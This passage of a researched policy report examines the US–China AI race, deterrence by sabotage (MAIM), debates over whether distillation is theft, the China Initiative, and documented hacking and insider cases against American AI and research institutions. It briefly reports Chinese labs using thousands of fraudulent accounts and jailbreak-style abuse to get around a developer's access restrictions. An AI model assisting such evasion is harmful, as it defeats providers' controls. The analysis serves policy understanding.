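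In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager dropped the original model's assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. They found that knowledge of a rival can raise or lower the danger depending on the kind of race. In the original model, two equal teams that know they are equal choose no safety at all, because the slightest extra corner-cutting wins the race. If luck affects each team's score by anything from 0 to 1, a small cut in safety only slightly improves a team's chance of winning, and both teams go back to a safety of one half.

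A race between the United States and China is more complicated than either model, because both countries have several competing developers and one government may know far more than the other. Still, the models give reason to doubt that secrecy is always safer. Their results suggest that the United States should worry most about spying when the two countries are nearly level, and that a country with a long lead might do well to let its rival see how far ahead it is.

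### Spying that reassures

Espionage sometimes calmed exaggerated fears during the Cold War. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans believed the Soviets were far ahead in long-range missiles. In June 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers for these missiles. By September, satellite photographs had helped lower the estimate to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four.

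The United States continued its buildup even after its intelligence improved, and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Manhattan Project, which began out of fear of a German bomb, had also continued after evidence arrived in late 1944 that Germany wasn't close to having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at that point, but almost all of the other scientists stayed.

Spying did more good when it supported an agreement. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of verification, the diplomatic term for satellites and other remote sensors. Each government could sign because it could check for itself whether the other was cheating.

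AI would be harder to check in this way. A satellite can find a data center and help analysts estimate its power supply, but it can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A hacker might find out. But while photographing a missile silo doesn't give a spy the missile, someone with enough access to inspect a model may well be able to copy it. Spying to verify an AI agreement could therefore involve theft that breaks the agreement.

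Inspections that both sides accept could avoid this problem. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid progress and prepare verification measures. These measures would have to show how a country is using its chips without revealing what it has built with them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that the great powers spy on each other and makes that spying part of its strategy. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They start from the idea that a state with AI far beyond human ability could dominate all the others. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that seems close to building such AI, rather than wait to be dominated.

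*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how rival governments could sabotage each other's AI projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. MAIM begins with espionage, because a government has to know what its rival is building before it can decide whether to interfere. The government could then have insiders secretly damage a training run, attack the project's computers openly, or, as a last resort, bomb data centers. The paper's expert version denies calling for attacks and describes MAIM as a dynamic that "may soon exist between major powers."

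Under MAIM, poor security is part of the deterrent. If China can spy on an American project and sabotage it, the United States has less reason to race for dominance, and the same is true for China if the United States can do this to a Chinese project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want developers to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but security good enough to keep out other states as well would weaken the deterrent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, "resulting in a dangerously unstable situation."

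The paper still describes deterrence as worth exploring, because it slows both countries rather than speeding up one. It says deterrence probably could not stop progress permanently, and warns that it could lead to war. Theft makes deterrence harder, because an intruder who can damage a model can probably also copy it, and sabotaging the original does nothing to the copy. MAIM also requires each government to judge correctly when its rival is near the threshold, since a false alarm could start the conflict that the threat was supposed to prevent.

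### Race framing and its critics

In all of these arguments, two countries are competing for a prize that only one can win. This framing of AI as a race became common in 2017. That July, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned that talk of a race could do harm even if no race was taking place, because it makes countries feel threatened and leaves less room to discuss risks together. They thought a real race would tempt developers to neglect safety and might lead to war, and that its winner might hold too much power. They wanted governments to present AI as a shared project instead.

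American policy has favored competing over slowing down. In 2021 a national commission led by Schmidt told Congress that the United States had to win the competition with China, and the Trump administration titled its AI plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race." Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that year in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence, and that American claims about a race could become self-fulfilling. Alexander similarly argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that Chinese leaders would not be so relaxed about American models being a year or two ahead if they really believed in superintelligence.

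Some Chinese engineers do feel that they are in a race. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to take over his specialty within a year. Liu writes that if he stopped, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." His reasons are mostly commercial, but he also says that he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, so Amodei's argument for staying ahead can evidently motivate Chinese engineers as well.

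Bauschard's main complaint is that the word "lead" is too vague for how much depends on it. A lead matters if it lets one side do something its rival can't counter, such as disable the rival's weapons. Bauschard also warns that Beijing, facing an overwhelming American lead, could decide to act before it was too late, perhaps against Taiwan.

In what political scientists call a security dilemma, one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which responds in kind. A critic quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* faults Amodei for not discussing this problem. Framing AI development as a race can also make AI companies more attractive targets for spies. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese robotics researcher whom Stan quotes, said that once AI is supposed to determine national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure." The more Americans describe Anthropic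 or OpenAI as strategic assets, the easier it is for China to defend spying on them under the distinction Obama drew in 2015.

### If China doesn't slow down

Supporters of racing reply that an American slowdown helps only if China slows down too. Leavy (2026) makes this objection in the headline *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. In a May 2025 interview, Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*. Asked about a pause, he said he didn't know whether the United States could take one, because China might carry on. The story was meant to show the danger of racing, but it can also leave a reader more worried about China.

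The objection is strong against a long halt by one country but weaker against Amodei's plan, which would not give up the lead. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable." The remaining dispute is over how long the lead is and how well American developers can protect it.

An agreement with China would answer the objection directly. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Within a week President Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, published a more ambitious proposal for a joint American-Chinese laboratory that would give both countries the most powerful AI at the same time. That would remove much of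 the reason to steal it but require far more trust than either government has shown.

Beijing's first response to Amodei was hostile. The commerce ministry called his September essay proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI." According to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), the state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook." Chinese researchers objected that Amodei wanted to cooperate with China and contain it at the same time. The two are compatible, since Washington signed arms control treaties with Moscow while denying it advanced technology. But Chinese leaders have less reason to agree to a slowdown if they expect chip restrictions to continue whatever they do.

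Another answer is that slowing the leader may slow its followers. *America First* suggests that American companies could agree to release new abilities more slowly, which would give foreign developers less to learn from. The companies could keep improving their models internally to preserve their lead. The essay calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much each foreign release depends on American models.

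Alexander answers that the United States should keep its advantage in computing power and protect its secrets from Chinese espionage. This doesn't require China's consent, and people who want to race can support it too. Protecting secrets would be especially necessary if American companies held back their best models, because Chinese developers could no longer copy those models by querying them. Breaking in or recruiting an employee would become the main way to get them.

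## The view that the threat is exaggerated or misdescribed

People who want to race China and people who want to slow down both treat Chinese theft as a serious danger, but skeptics raise four objections. Chinese officials and scholars say China owes its progress in AI mainly to its own engineers. Some American lawyers and AI researchers say training on another model's answers isn't theft. Critics of the AI and security industries say companies profit from alarm. Civil rights groups say the hunt for spies harms innocent Chinese-born scientists, whom American AI depends on.

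### China's own engineers

In September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of copying American models "at an industrial scale." Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, answered that China's progress came from "high-level technological self-reliance and strength," according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

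Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* had made a fuller version of this argument in May 2026. It argues that distillation can bring one model close to another on particular tasks but can't transfer the design of the network. It credits DeepSeek with Multi-head Latent Attention, which shrinks the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text, and with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which lets a model skip the less relevant parts. DeepSeek published both methods, so others can check that they work. The paper also cites mixture of experts, which saves computing power by using only part of the model for each word. That example is weaker, because Google researchers had applied the method to language models by 2017.

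China has the researchers it needs to develop AI. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the people behind DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they knew, 145 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, but only ten of the 31 who worked on all seven papers had done so. The 80 researchers with American experience were the most cited, so American universities have helped DeepSeek substantially, though lawfully.

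The Economist reported in March 2026 that half of the authors at the December 2025 NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, began their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. Of those with a first degree from China, 68 percent had stayed there, compared with about a third in 2019. The Economist acknowledges that these figures may overstate China's strength, because Chinese scientists often need conference papers for promotion while many of the best American researchers work for secretive companies.

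This evidence shows that China could build good models without stealing, but not that it did. An engineer who can invent a new form of attention can also make good use of a stolen method. Chinese developers also publish much more about their designs than about their training data, where copied answers would appear. Fudan's examples refute the crude claim that Chinese companies only copy, but they don't show how much distillation adds to the companies' own work.

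### Is it theft?

In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, written for LawAI, Bahrad Sokhansanj (2026) examines the kinds of American law that might make distillation theft and finds that none fits well. Sokhansanj explains that copyright protects a developer's code, which the distiller never sees, but doesn't protect a model's answers unless a human contributed enough to them. Patent law doesn't fit either, and the leading developers haven't claimed that distillation infringes any patents. Trade secret law covers only what a company makes reasonable efforts to hide, but anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers.

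Distillation often breaks a developer's terms of service. But since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, using a system for a forbidden purpose is generally not a computer crime if the user was allowed to access that part of it. Sokhansanj adds that "theft" would have no clear limit if it covered every breach of terms.

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, calls "distillation attacks" a "horrible term" in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. He would call what the Chinese companies did jailbreaking or abuse, because distillation itself is standard practice. Elon Musk, asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, answered, "Partly." Nvidia trained its latest Nemotron models largely on the outputs of Chinese models.

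Fudan's researchers see a double standard. They note that the company behind Cursor, an American coding tool, launched a model in March without saying it was built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. This comparison is rather unfair, because Moonshot had released K2.5's weights for others to build on. Their better example is that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded about seven million pirated books for training.

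The White House has accepted part of the objection. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration treats small-scale or authorized distillation as normal and reserves the word "theft" for industrial-scale copying that uses fraudulent accounts, evades access controls or violates companies' terms. Sokhansanj considers the last of these criteria too broad.

The allegations go beyond a breach of terms, though. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic alleges that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around its ban on customers in their region. Sokhansanj agrees that using false accounts to regain access after being cut off could break the computer fraud law. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public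 state website to extract protected records.

The trade secret argument would also be stronger if distillers obtained the reasoning that developers hide from customers. Sokhansanj sees no evidence that they have obtained it, though Lambert writes that Chinese laboratories are trying to.

"Theft" is probably the wrong legal word for distillation, although some of the conduct around it may be criminal. The distinction matters for the choice of remedy. AI companies can close fraudulent accounts without Congress making a model's answers into property, a change that would also restrict American universities and small companies. The distinction matters much less for national security, where the harm depends on what the copier learns.

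### Who profits from alarm

Security companies publish some of their findings for free and sell the rest. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 of them by companies. They concluded that companies publish such reports mainly as marketing, and quoted a researcher at the security company Kaspersky who described the purpose as "a PR-coup." They also concluded that companies therefore favor novel techniques and prominent victims in what they publish.

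The bias measured in public threat reporting was neglect of victims who can't pay for protection, such as dissidents and charities. That would tend to understate attacks on universities and small think tanks, not exaggerate them. But AI policy has become a prominent subject, so reports of hacking in this field are now better advertising for security firms. A rise in public reports since 2025 therefore doesn't by itself show that attacks have increased.

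A second bias favors the United States. *The rise of responsible behavior* (Yoffe, Matania and Sommer, 2025) finds that Western security companies' reports on Western hackers became fewer and less detailed between 2010 and 2022, and attributes this partly to geopolitics. Counting published reports therefore overestimates China's share of the world's hacking.

Some critics point to AI companies' commercial interests. Researchers at Fudan argue that a company that spends billions of dollars training a model has strong reason to want government help against a rival that can imitate it cheaply. After Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused it of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that open models would be "regulated out of existence," as quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper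 mounts*. Meta had given away the weights of its own models, so he was not neutral either. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

These are good reasons to check the companies' claims, but they don't make the claims false. Sacks himself said in 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. It also lists similar findings by Google and Microsoft. The companies' agreement is only moderate support, because each sees different traffic but all have the same motive and could all exaggerate.

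Courts provide a better check, since defendants can contest the evidence. On November 24, 2026, a jury in New York convicted the Chinese technology company Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*). The jurors found Huawei guilty on ten of 12 counts but acquitted it of racketeering and conspiracy to obstruct justice (Morales, 2026, *Huawei convicted of money laundering, conspiracy to steal trade secrets, and fraud*), so they evidently didn't accept the prosecutors' whole case. In June an American citizen, Thomas Weir Pauken II, pleaded guilty to spying for China. His task was to steal Justice Department information to help launch a cyber-espionage campaign, according to Fadilpašić (2026, *US citizen pleads guilty to spying for the People's Republic of China*).

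Neither case was about AI or tested a security company's claims about a particular group of hackers. The 2020 charges against the company behind TA415 came closer to such a test, because they supported the findings of years of private tracking, but an indictment is only an accusation.

Proofpoint was also cautious in its report on TA419. Otto (2026), in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*, notes that the company didn't directly link the group to the Chinese government or say that the group had broken into any account.

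### Beijing's denials and its own accusations

On August 26, 2026, the Justice Department and the FBI announced that they had seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms. They said a state-sponsored Chinese group called QTFY had built and run the platforms. The targets included NASA, the Senate and the Federal Reserve, according to The News International's *China hits back at US ‘state-sponsored’ cyberattack allegations* (2026).

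Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, replied the next day that the American statement "lacks evidence and confuses right and wrong," as quoted in Feng's *China rejects US cyber smear* (2026). Lin said that China opposes hacking and combats it under its own laws, and called the United States the world's largest "hacking empire." He also complained that Washington had never answered China's accusations, according to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026).

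Lin's main example was the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said it had solid evidence that the NSA had attacked the center. According to the ministry, the Americans broke into employees' phones in 2022 through a foreign brand's messaging service, and later used 42 hacking tools against the center's network. China's national computer emergency team published a technical analysis that matched some of the tools to NSA software.

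That analysis uses the same kind of reasoning that Western security companies use, and has a similar weakness. Hackers calling themselves the Shadow Brokers leaked a large collection of NSA tools in 2017, so others have been able to copy them since. The accusation is still plausible. Newspapers reported in 2014 that documents Edward Snowden took from the NSA showed the agency had broken into Huawei's servers.

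American hacking weakens Washington's moral complaint about espionage, but it isn't evidence that China doesn't hack. Beijing's blanket denial is hard to believe because prosecutors have described i-Soon's contracts and prices in detail, and because Beijing issues the same denial whether the American evidence is strong or weak. The domain seizures are weaker evidence than a conviction, because a judge can approve a seizure without hearing from the accused.

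### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a program to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft meant to benefit the Chinese government. The department defended this focus by saying that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would help the Chinese state (Department of Justice 2021). But that figure covers only the cases prosecutors brought, and China's share of actual espionage may differ.

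Many of the cases didn't involve spying. John C. Yang, who heads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, told Congress in June 2026 (*Testimony of John C. Yang*) that a senior official had directed all 94 federal prosecutors' offices to bring cases, with no apparent reason to think each district had any. He said almost 90 percent of the defendants were of Asian descent. He also cited a count by *MIT Technology Review* of 77 cases, of which only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the others accused researchers of failing to disclose Chinese jobs or funding.

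Rowe found in the *William & Mary Law Review* that almost all of the professors in the China Initiative cases examined had been convicted of some crime, but that prosecutors had charged none of them with economic espionage. Several prominent cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of all charges in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against the MIT engineer Gang Chen four months later, according to NextShark's *Trump’s China Initiative could soon make a comeback*. A judge threw out three of the four convictions against Franklin Tao, a chemical engineer in Kansas, according to Robitzski in *Department of Justice Ends Controversial China Initiative*, and an appeals court reversed the last in 2024.

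The Justice Department retired the China Initiative in February 2022 and set a higher bar for charging academics (Ambrose 2022, *Discarding 'China Initiative' Label, DOJ Pledges Prosecutorial Restraint on Research Security*).

### What suspicion costs

In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent said they felt racially profiled by the US government. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in *'China Initiative 2.0' Revival Risks Undermine U.S. Innovation* (2026), reported that a study by researchers at Princeton, Harvard and MIT found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose 75 percent after the China Initiative began. According to NextShark, 900 left in 2010 and more than 2,600 in 2021.

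The Initiative can't explain all of that increase. The longer comparison starts eight years before the Initiative began and ends during the pandemic, when travel between the two countries was difficult. Chinese universities and companies had also become much more attractive. The survey is better evidence of fear, though it doesn't show how many people left because of that fear.

American AI would suffer if its researchers from China left. The Economist found that about 35 percent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions have a first degree from China, as many as have one from the United States. On a leaked list of the staff of Meta's "superintelligence lab," half came from China. Mahmood treats a similar figure as a security risk, but it also shows how much American AI depends on these researchers.

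Most leading Chinese AI researchers in the United States have stayed so far. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3. His return was legal and probably did more for Chinese AI than most thefts could. The United States also seems to be attracting fewer new researchers from China, since a growing share of Chinese graduates never leave.

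NextShark's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* reports that the House Appropriations Committee voted 34–28 in 2025 to advance a spending package with instructions to restore the China Initiative's policies. Lawmakers removed the instructions after scientists and Asian American groups protested.

Other measures went ahead. WilmerHale's *DOJ Revives China Initiative Tactics* (2025) describes how the Justice Department now uses the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, to pursue universities over researchers' ties to China. Clay Zhu, a California lawyer quoted in Science and Technology Daily, called the new approach "quieter, but it's more effective." Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. These measures don't apply to AI companies,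 but universities train many of the people those companies later hire.

Defenders of tougher enforcement answer that insiders do steal. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) describes insider theft and collaboration that disguises technology transfer as parts of an "elaborate espionage ecosystem," though it also calls the movement of talent legitimate and even beneficial. The Justice Department's China Initiative led to guilty verdicts in clear cases of economic espionage, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart*. Yang doesn't dispute that Chinese espionage is a real problem but objects to treating ethnicity as evidence of it.

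Simple arithmetic supports Yang. If ten of 10,000 Chinese-born researchers were stealing secrets, a screening program that flagged 90 percent of the thieves and 5 percent of everyone else would flag nine thieves and about 500 innocent people. The real numbers are unknown, but as long as thieves are rare, most of the people such a program flags will be innocent.

Watching for suspicious conduct would work better than screening employees by birthplace. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted in January, copied company files into a notes app, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A company can look for that conduct in all its employees, wherever they were born.

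## How much Chinese state hacking of American AI research has been shown

Hackers with apparent ties to China have tried to break into the computers of people at a leading American AI company. Another China-linked group spent more than two years inside a North American medical research institution and searched its email for AI and many other subjects. But there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has stolen a frontier model or the methods for training one. A Google employee committed the best-documented theft of AI secrets, and the judge found too little evidence that the employee meant to help the Chinese government.

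### Phishing at OpenAI

In May 2024 hackers emailed a few American AI specialists about an AI tool. An attachment carried SugarGh0st, a program that records keystrokes and lets an intruder control a computer remotely. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* counted fewer than ten targets, all of whom seemed to have direct ties to one AI organization. Proofpoint didn't name the organization or say whether anyone had opened the attachment.

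The evidence of a Chinese state operation was thin. SugarGh0st is a modified version of Gh0stRAT, an old program that Chinese-speaking hackers often use, and analysts found traces of Chinese in the hackers' material. Proofpoint had nothing else to strengthen the attribution and couldn't tie the emails to a specific state objective with high confidence. It thought the hackers were probably after unpublished information about generative AI, because they chose AI experts and wanted an introduction to "technical personnel." That inference is fair, but a company or a freelance thief could have had the same goal.

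The group's earlier targets are slightly better evidence of a government customer. They included an American telecommunications company, an international media organization and a South Asian government body, and few private buyers would want information from all three.

Proofpoint also noted that on May 8, 2024, Reuters reported that Washington was working on limits to Chinese access to generative AI, and suggested that such limits might lead hackers to target people with inside knowledge. But Proofpoint first saw the malicious files that same day, so the hackers had almost certainly prepared them before the report. They may still have been motivated by export controls, because the United States had been restricting chip sales to China since October 2022.

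In an October 2024 report on the misuse of its models, OpenAI said that the same group, which it called a suspected China-based adversary, had emailed its employees while posing as a ChatGPT user who needed technical help. OpenAI's security systems kept the emails out of work inboxes, and the company considered the attempt a failure. The attachment had the same name as the one Proofpoint had listed in May, so the two companies were probably describing the same emails, and their accounts should be counted as one attack.

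### The 2023 breach of OpenAI's messages

A different hacker did get into OpenAI in early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the intruder had entered the company's internal messaging system and taken details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The intruder didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

OpenAI's executives told the staff about the breach in April 2023 but didn't tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. If they were right, the breach wasn't Chinese espionage, although people often mention it in discussions of the subject. The company has not published its reasons for that belief, so outsiders can't judge them.

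This may still be the closest public example of someone stealing algorithmic secrets from a frontier developer. Engineers' conversations about unfinished work are an obvious place to find unpublished methods. If one person could read them, a state's hackers surely could have too, at least with OpenAI's defenses in early 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, warned the company's board in a memo at the time that OpenAI was doing too little to keep the Chinese government from stealing its secrets.

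### Two years inside medical research

In June 2026, Google's security researchers described a much more successful operation and attributed it to a group they call UNC6508 (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026, *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor*). The group broke into organizations in the United States and Canada through REDCap, a program that medical researchers use to build surveys and databases.

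The researchers traced one intrusion, at a medical research university, in detail:

1. In September 2023 the hackers got into the university's REDCap server. Google couldn't establish how.
2. Three months later they installed custom software that recorded users' passwords and survived updates to REDCap.
3. More than a year after the break-in, they used stolen passwords to enter an administrator's account.
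4. From that account they set up a rule that secretly sent copies of certain emails to a Gmail address they controlled.
5. The activity continued until November 2025.

Going by these dates, the hackers copied email for at most about 14 of the 26 months they had access. The rule picked out messages containing any of nearly 150 search terms, according to Reuters' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S., Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*. Some terms were the phone numbers and email addresses of specific people, and the others dealt with foreign policy, military strategy, advanced technology and medicine.

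AI was one of the group's many interests. Patrick Whitsell, one of the Google researchers, told Cybersecurity Dive that the hackers wanted information on medical research, American defense strategy and technology such as uncrewed vehicles. The known victims were hospitals, universities, military health institutions, professional associations and health regulators. Emails about AI at these organizations are more likely to be about medicine or defense than how to train a frontier model. Google hasn't said how many messages about AI the hackers copied.

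Google attributes the intrusions to UNC6508 "with high confidence," based on shared servers, the custom software and the choice of victims. Like Proofpoint's finding on TA415, that confidence concerns which group was responsible, not whether the group works for the Chinese state. On that question, Google says only that the group's priorities fit those of past Chinese state-sponsored spying. CyberScoop's *Google exposes China espionage group that’s been lurking in networks undetected* describes the group as working at the government's behest.

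The hackers searched for "Chikungunya," a mosquito-borne disease that began spreading in Guangdong province in July 2025, which supports the link to China. This evidence is only suggestive, because the disease also broke out in several other countries around that time. If the Guangdong outbreak prompted the search, someone was still choosing search terms less than five months before Google found the intrusion.

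The operation was probably larger than what Google found. Whitsell told CyberScoop that the known victims "likely represent only a fraction of a larger campaign" and that Google was still investigating other possible break-ins.

By September, Google was putting more emphasis on AI, saying that UNC6508 "specifically targets proprietary AI research" at academic, medical and military institutions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. The change could reflect new evidence, or just the report's focus on AI. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) explains that Google also suspects the group of installing a freely downloadable AI model on its victims' cloud computers. The hackers would be stealing computing power rather than AI research, and no AI company could see what they asked the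 model to do.

### What CrowdStrike's 58 percent measures

The security company CrowdStrike published the broadest figure, also in June 2026. It attributed more than 58 percent of "state-sponsored targeted intrusions" against technology companies in the year ending in March to groups linked to China (CrowdStrike, 2026). The title of its press release, "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build," was more dramatic than that finding.

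The 58 percent figure covers CrowdStrike's whole technology sector, not AI companies specifically, so it doesn't support that title. The sector includes computer hardware, chips, software, and IT services and consulting, according to Insurance Journal, and CrowdStrike named none of the targets. In its own summary of the findings, the company said only that AI capabilities were "likely a high-value target." None of its three examples of Chinese activity is a theft from an AI developer. In one, the hackers went after technology companies in East and Southeast Asia, particularly mail systems that might give them access to government messages, so the real targets were probably governments.

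The press release also makes a stronger claim than the summary about a group called Murky Panda. The summary says the group tried common passwords on accounts at more than 340 mostly American organizations in many industries, which doesn't mean it got in. The press release says the campaign "impacted" more than 340 American entities.

The figure also leaves out criminals, who do most of the hacking that CrowdStrike sees. The company separately counts intrusions in which a person typed commands on the victim's system. Criminals carried out 65 percent of those against technology companies, which leaves at most 35 percent for states. One North Korean group carried out 47 percent of the state-sponsored ones, so Chinese groups can have carried out at most about 19 percent of all such intrusions against technology companies (53 percent of 35 percent). The North Korean group's 47 percent and China's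 58 percent add up to more than 100, so they can't be shares of the same total.

CrowdStrike's report is decent evidence that China spies on technology companies more than any other state does, at least among the intrusions that CrowdStrike can see and attribute. It doesn't give the number of intrusions behind the 58 percent, so it can't show whether Chinese hacking of the sector is increasing. It also doesn't show how much of that hacking is related to AI.

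### The engineer who took Google's files

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, used access the company had given him, so he didn't need to hack anything. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The Wire China reports that prosecutors alleged a larger total of more than 14,000 pages containing 105 trade secrets.

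The files described how Google's AI supercomputers work. They covered the company's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. That software may have been the most useful part for a Chinese company, because a developer that can't buy the best chips has to get more out of large numbers of weaker ones. The Justice Department's description of the trade secrets doesn't mention model weights.

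Meanwhile, Ding was in talks in mid-2022 to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, promising to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international standards.

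In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called Ding's conviction the first for economic espionage involving AI.

On August 20, less than seven months after Ding was convicted, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions and let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had argued that Ding meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government. The judge saw no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding intended to give it the secrets. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off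 the Chinese government," as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

The sentence was light for a case the Justice Department had presented as a threat to national security. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison, but on September 1 Chhabria gave Ding one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller also reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction,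 according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

It isn't clear that anyone in China ever used the files. Ding's defense lawyer told the jury, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. The State Department, which can impose sanctions without proving its case to a jury, evidently thinks that others were involved. In October it sanctioned Zhisuan, the Beijing investment company MiraclePlus and three related entities, accusing them of taking part in or supporting significant theft of trade secrets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

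The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* concludes that the government "proved a theft and did not prove a state." Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence services, which is a reason to think the state could have obtained Google's files from Ding's company if it had wanted them, but isn't evidence that it did.

The ruling also shows how much the standard of proof matters. Prosecutors had Ding's files, his job talks and his application to the talent program, and a judge still found the link to the Chinese government too weak for a criminal conviction. Proofpoint had much less evidence about who sent the SugarGh0st emails. Security companies are right to warn their customers before they have proof beyond reasonable doubt, but their warnings don't establish who was responsible to that standard.

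Countries other than China might also benefit from insiders. In October 2026 a court ordered continued custody for a former OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Prosecutors cited the engineer's ties to Saudi Arabia, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*.

### Chinese hackers' use of Claude

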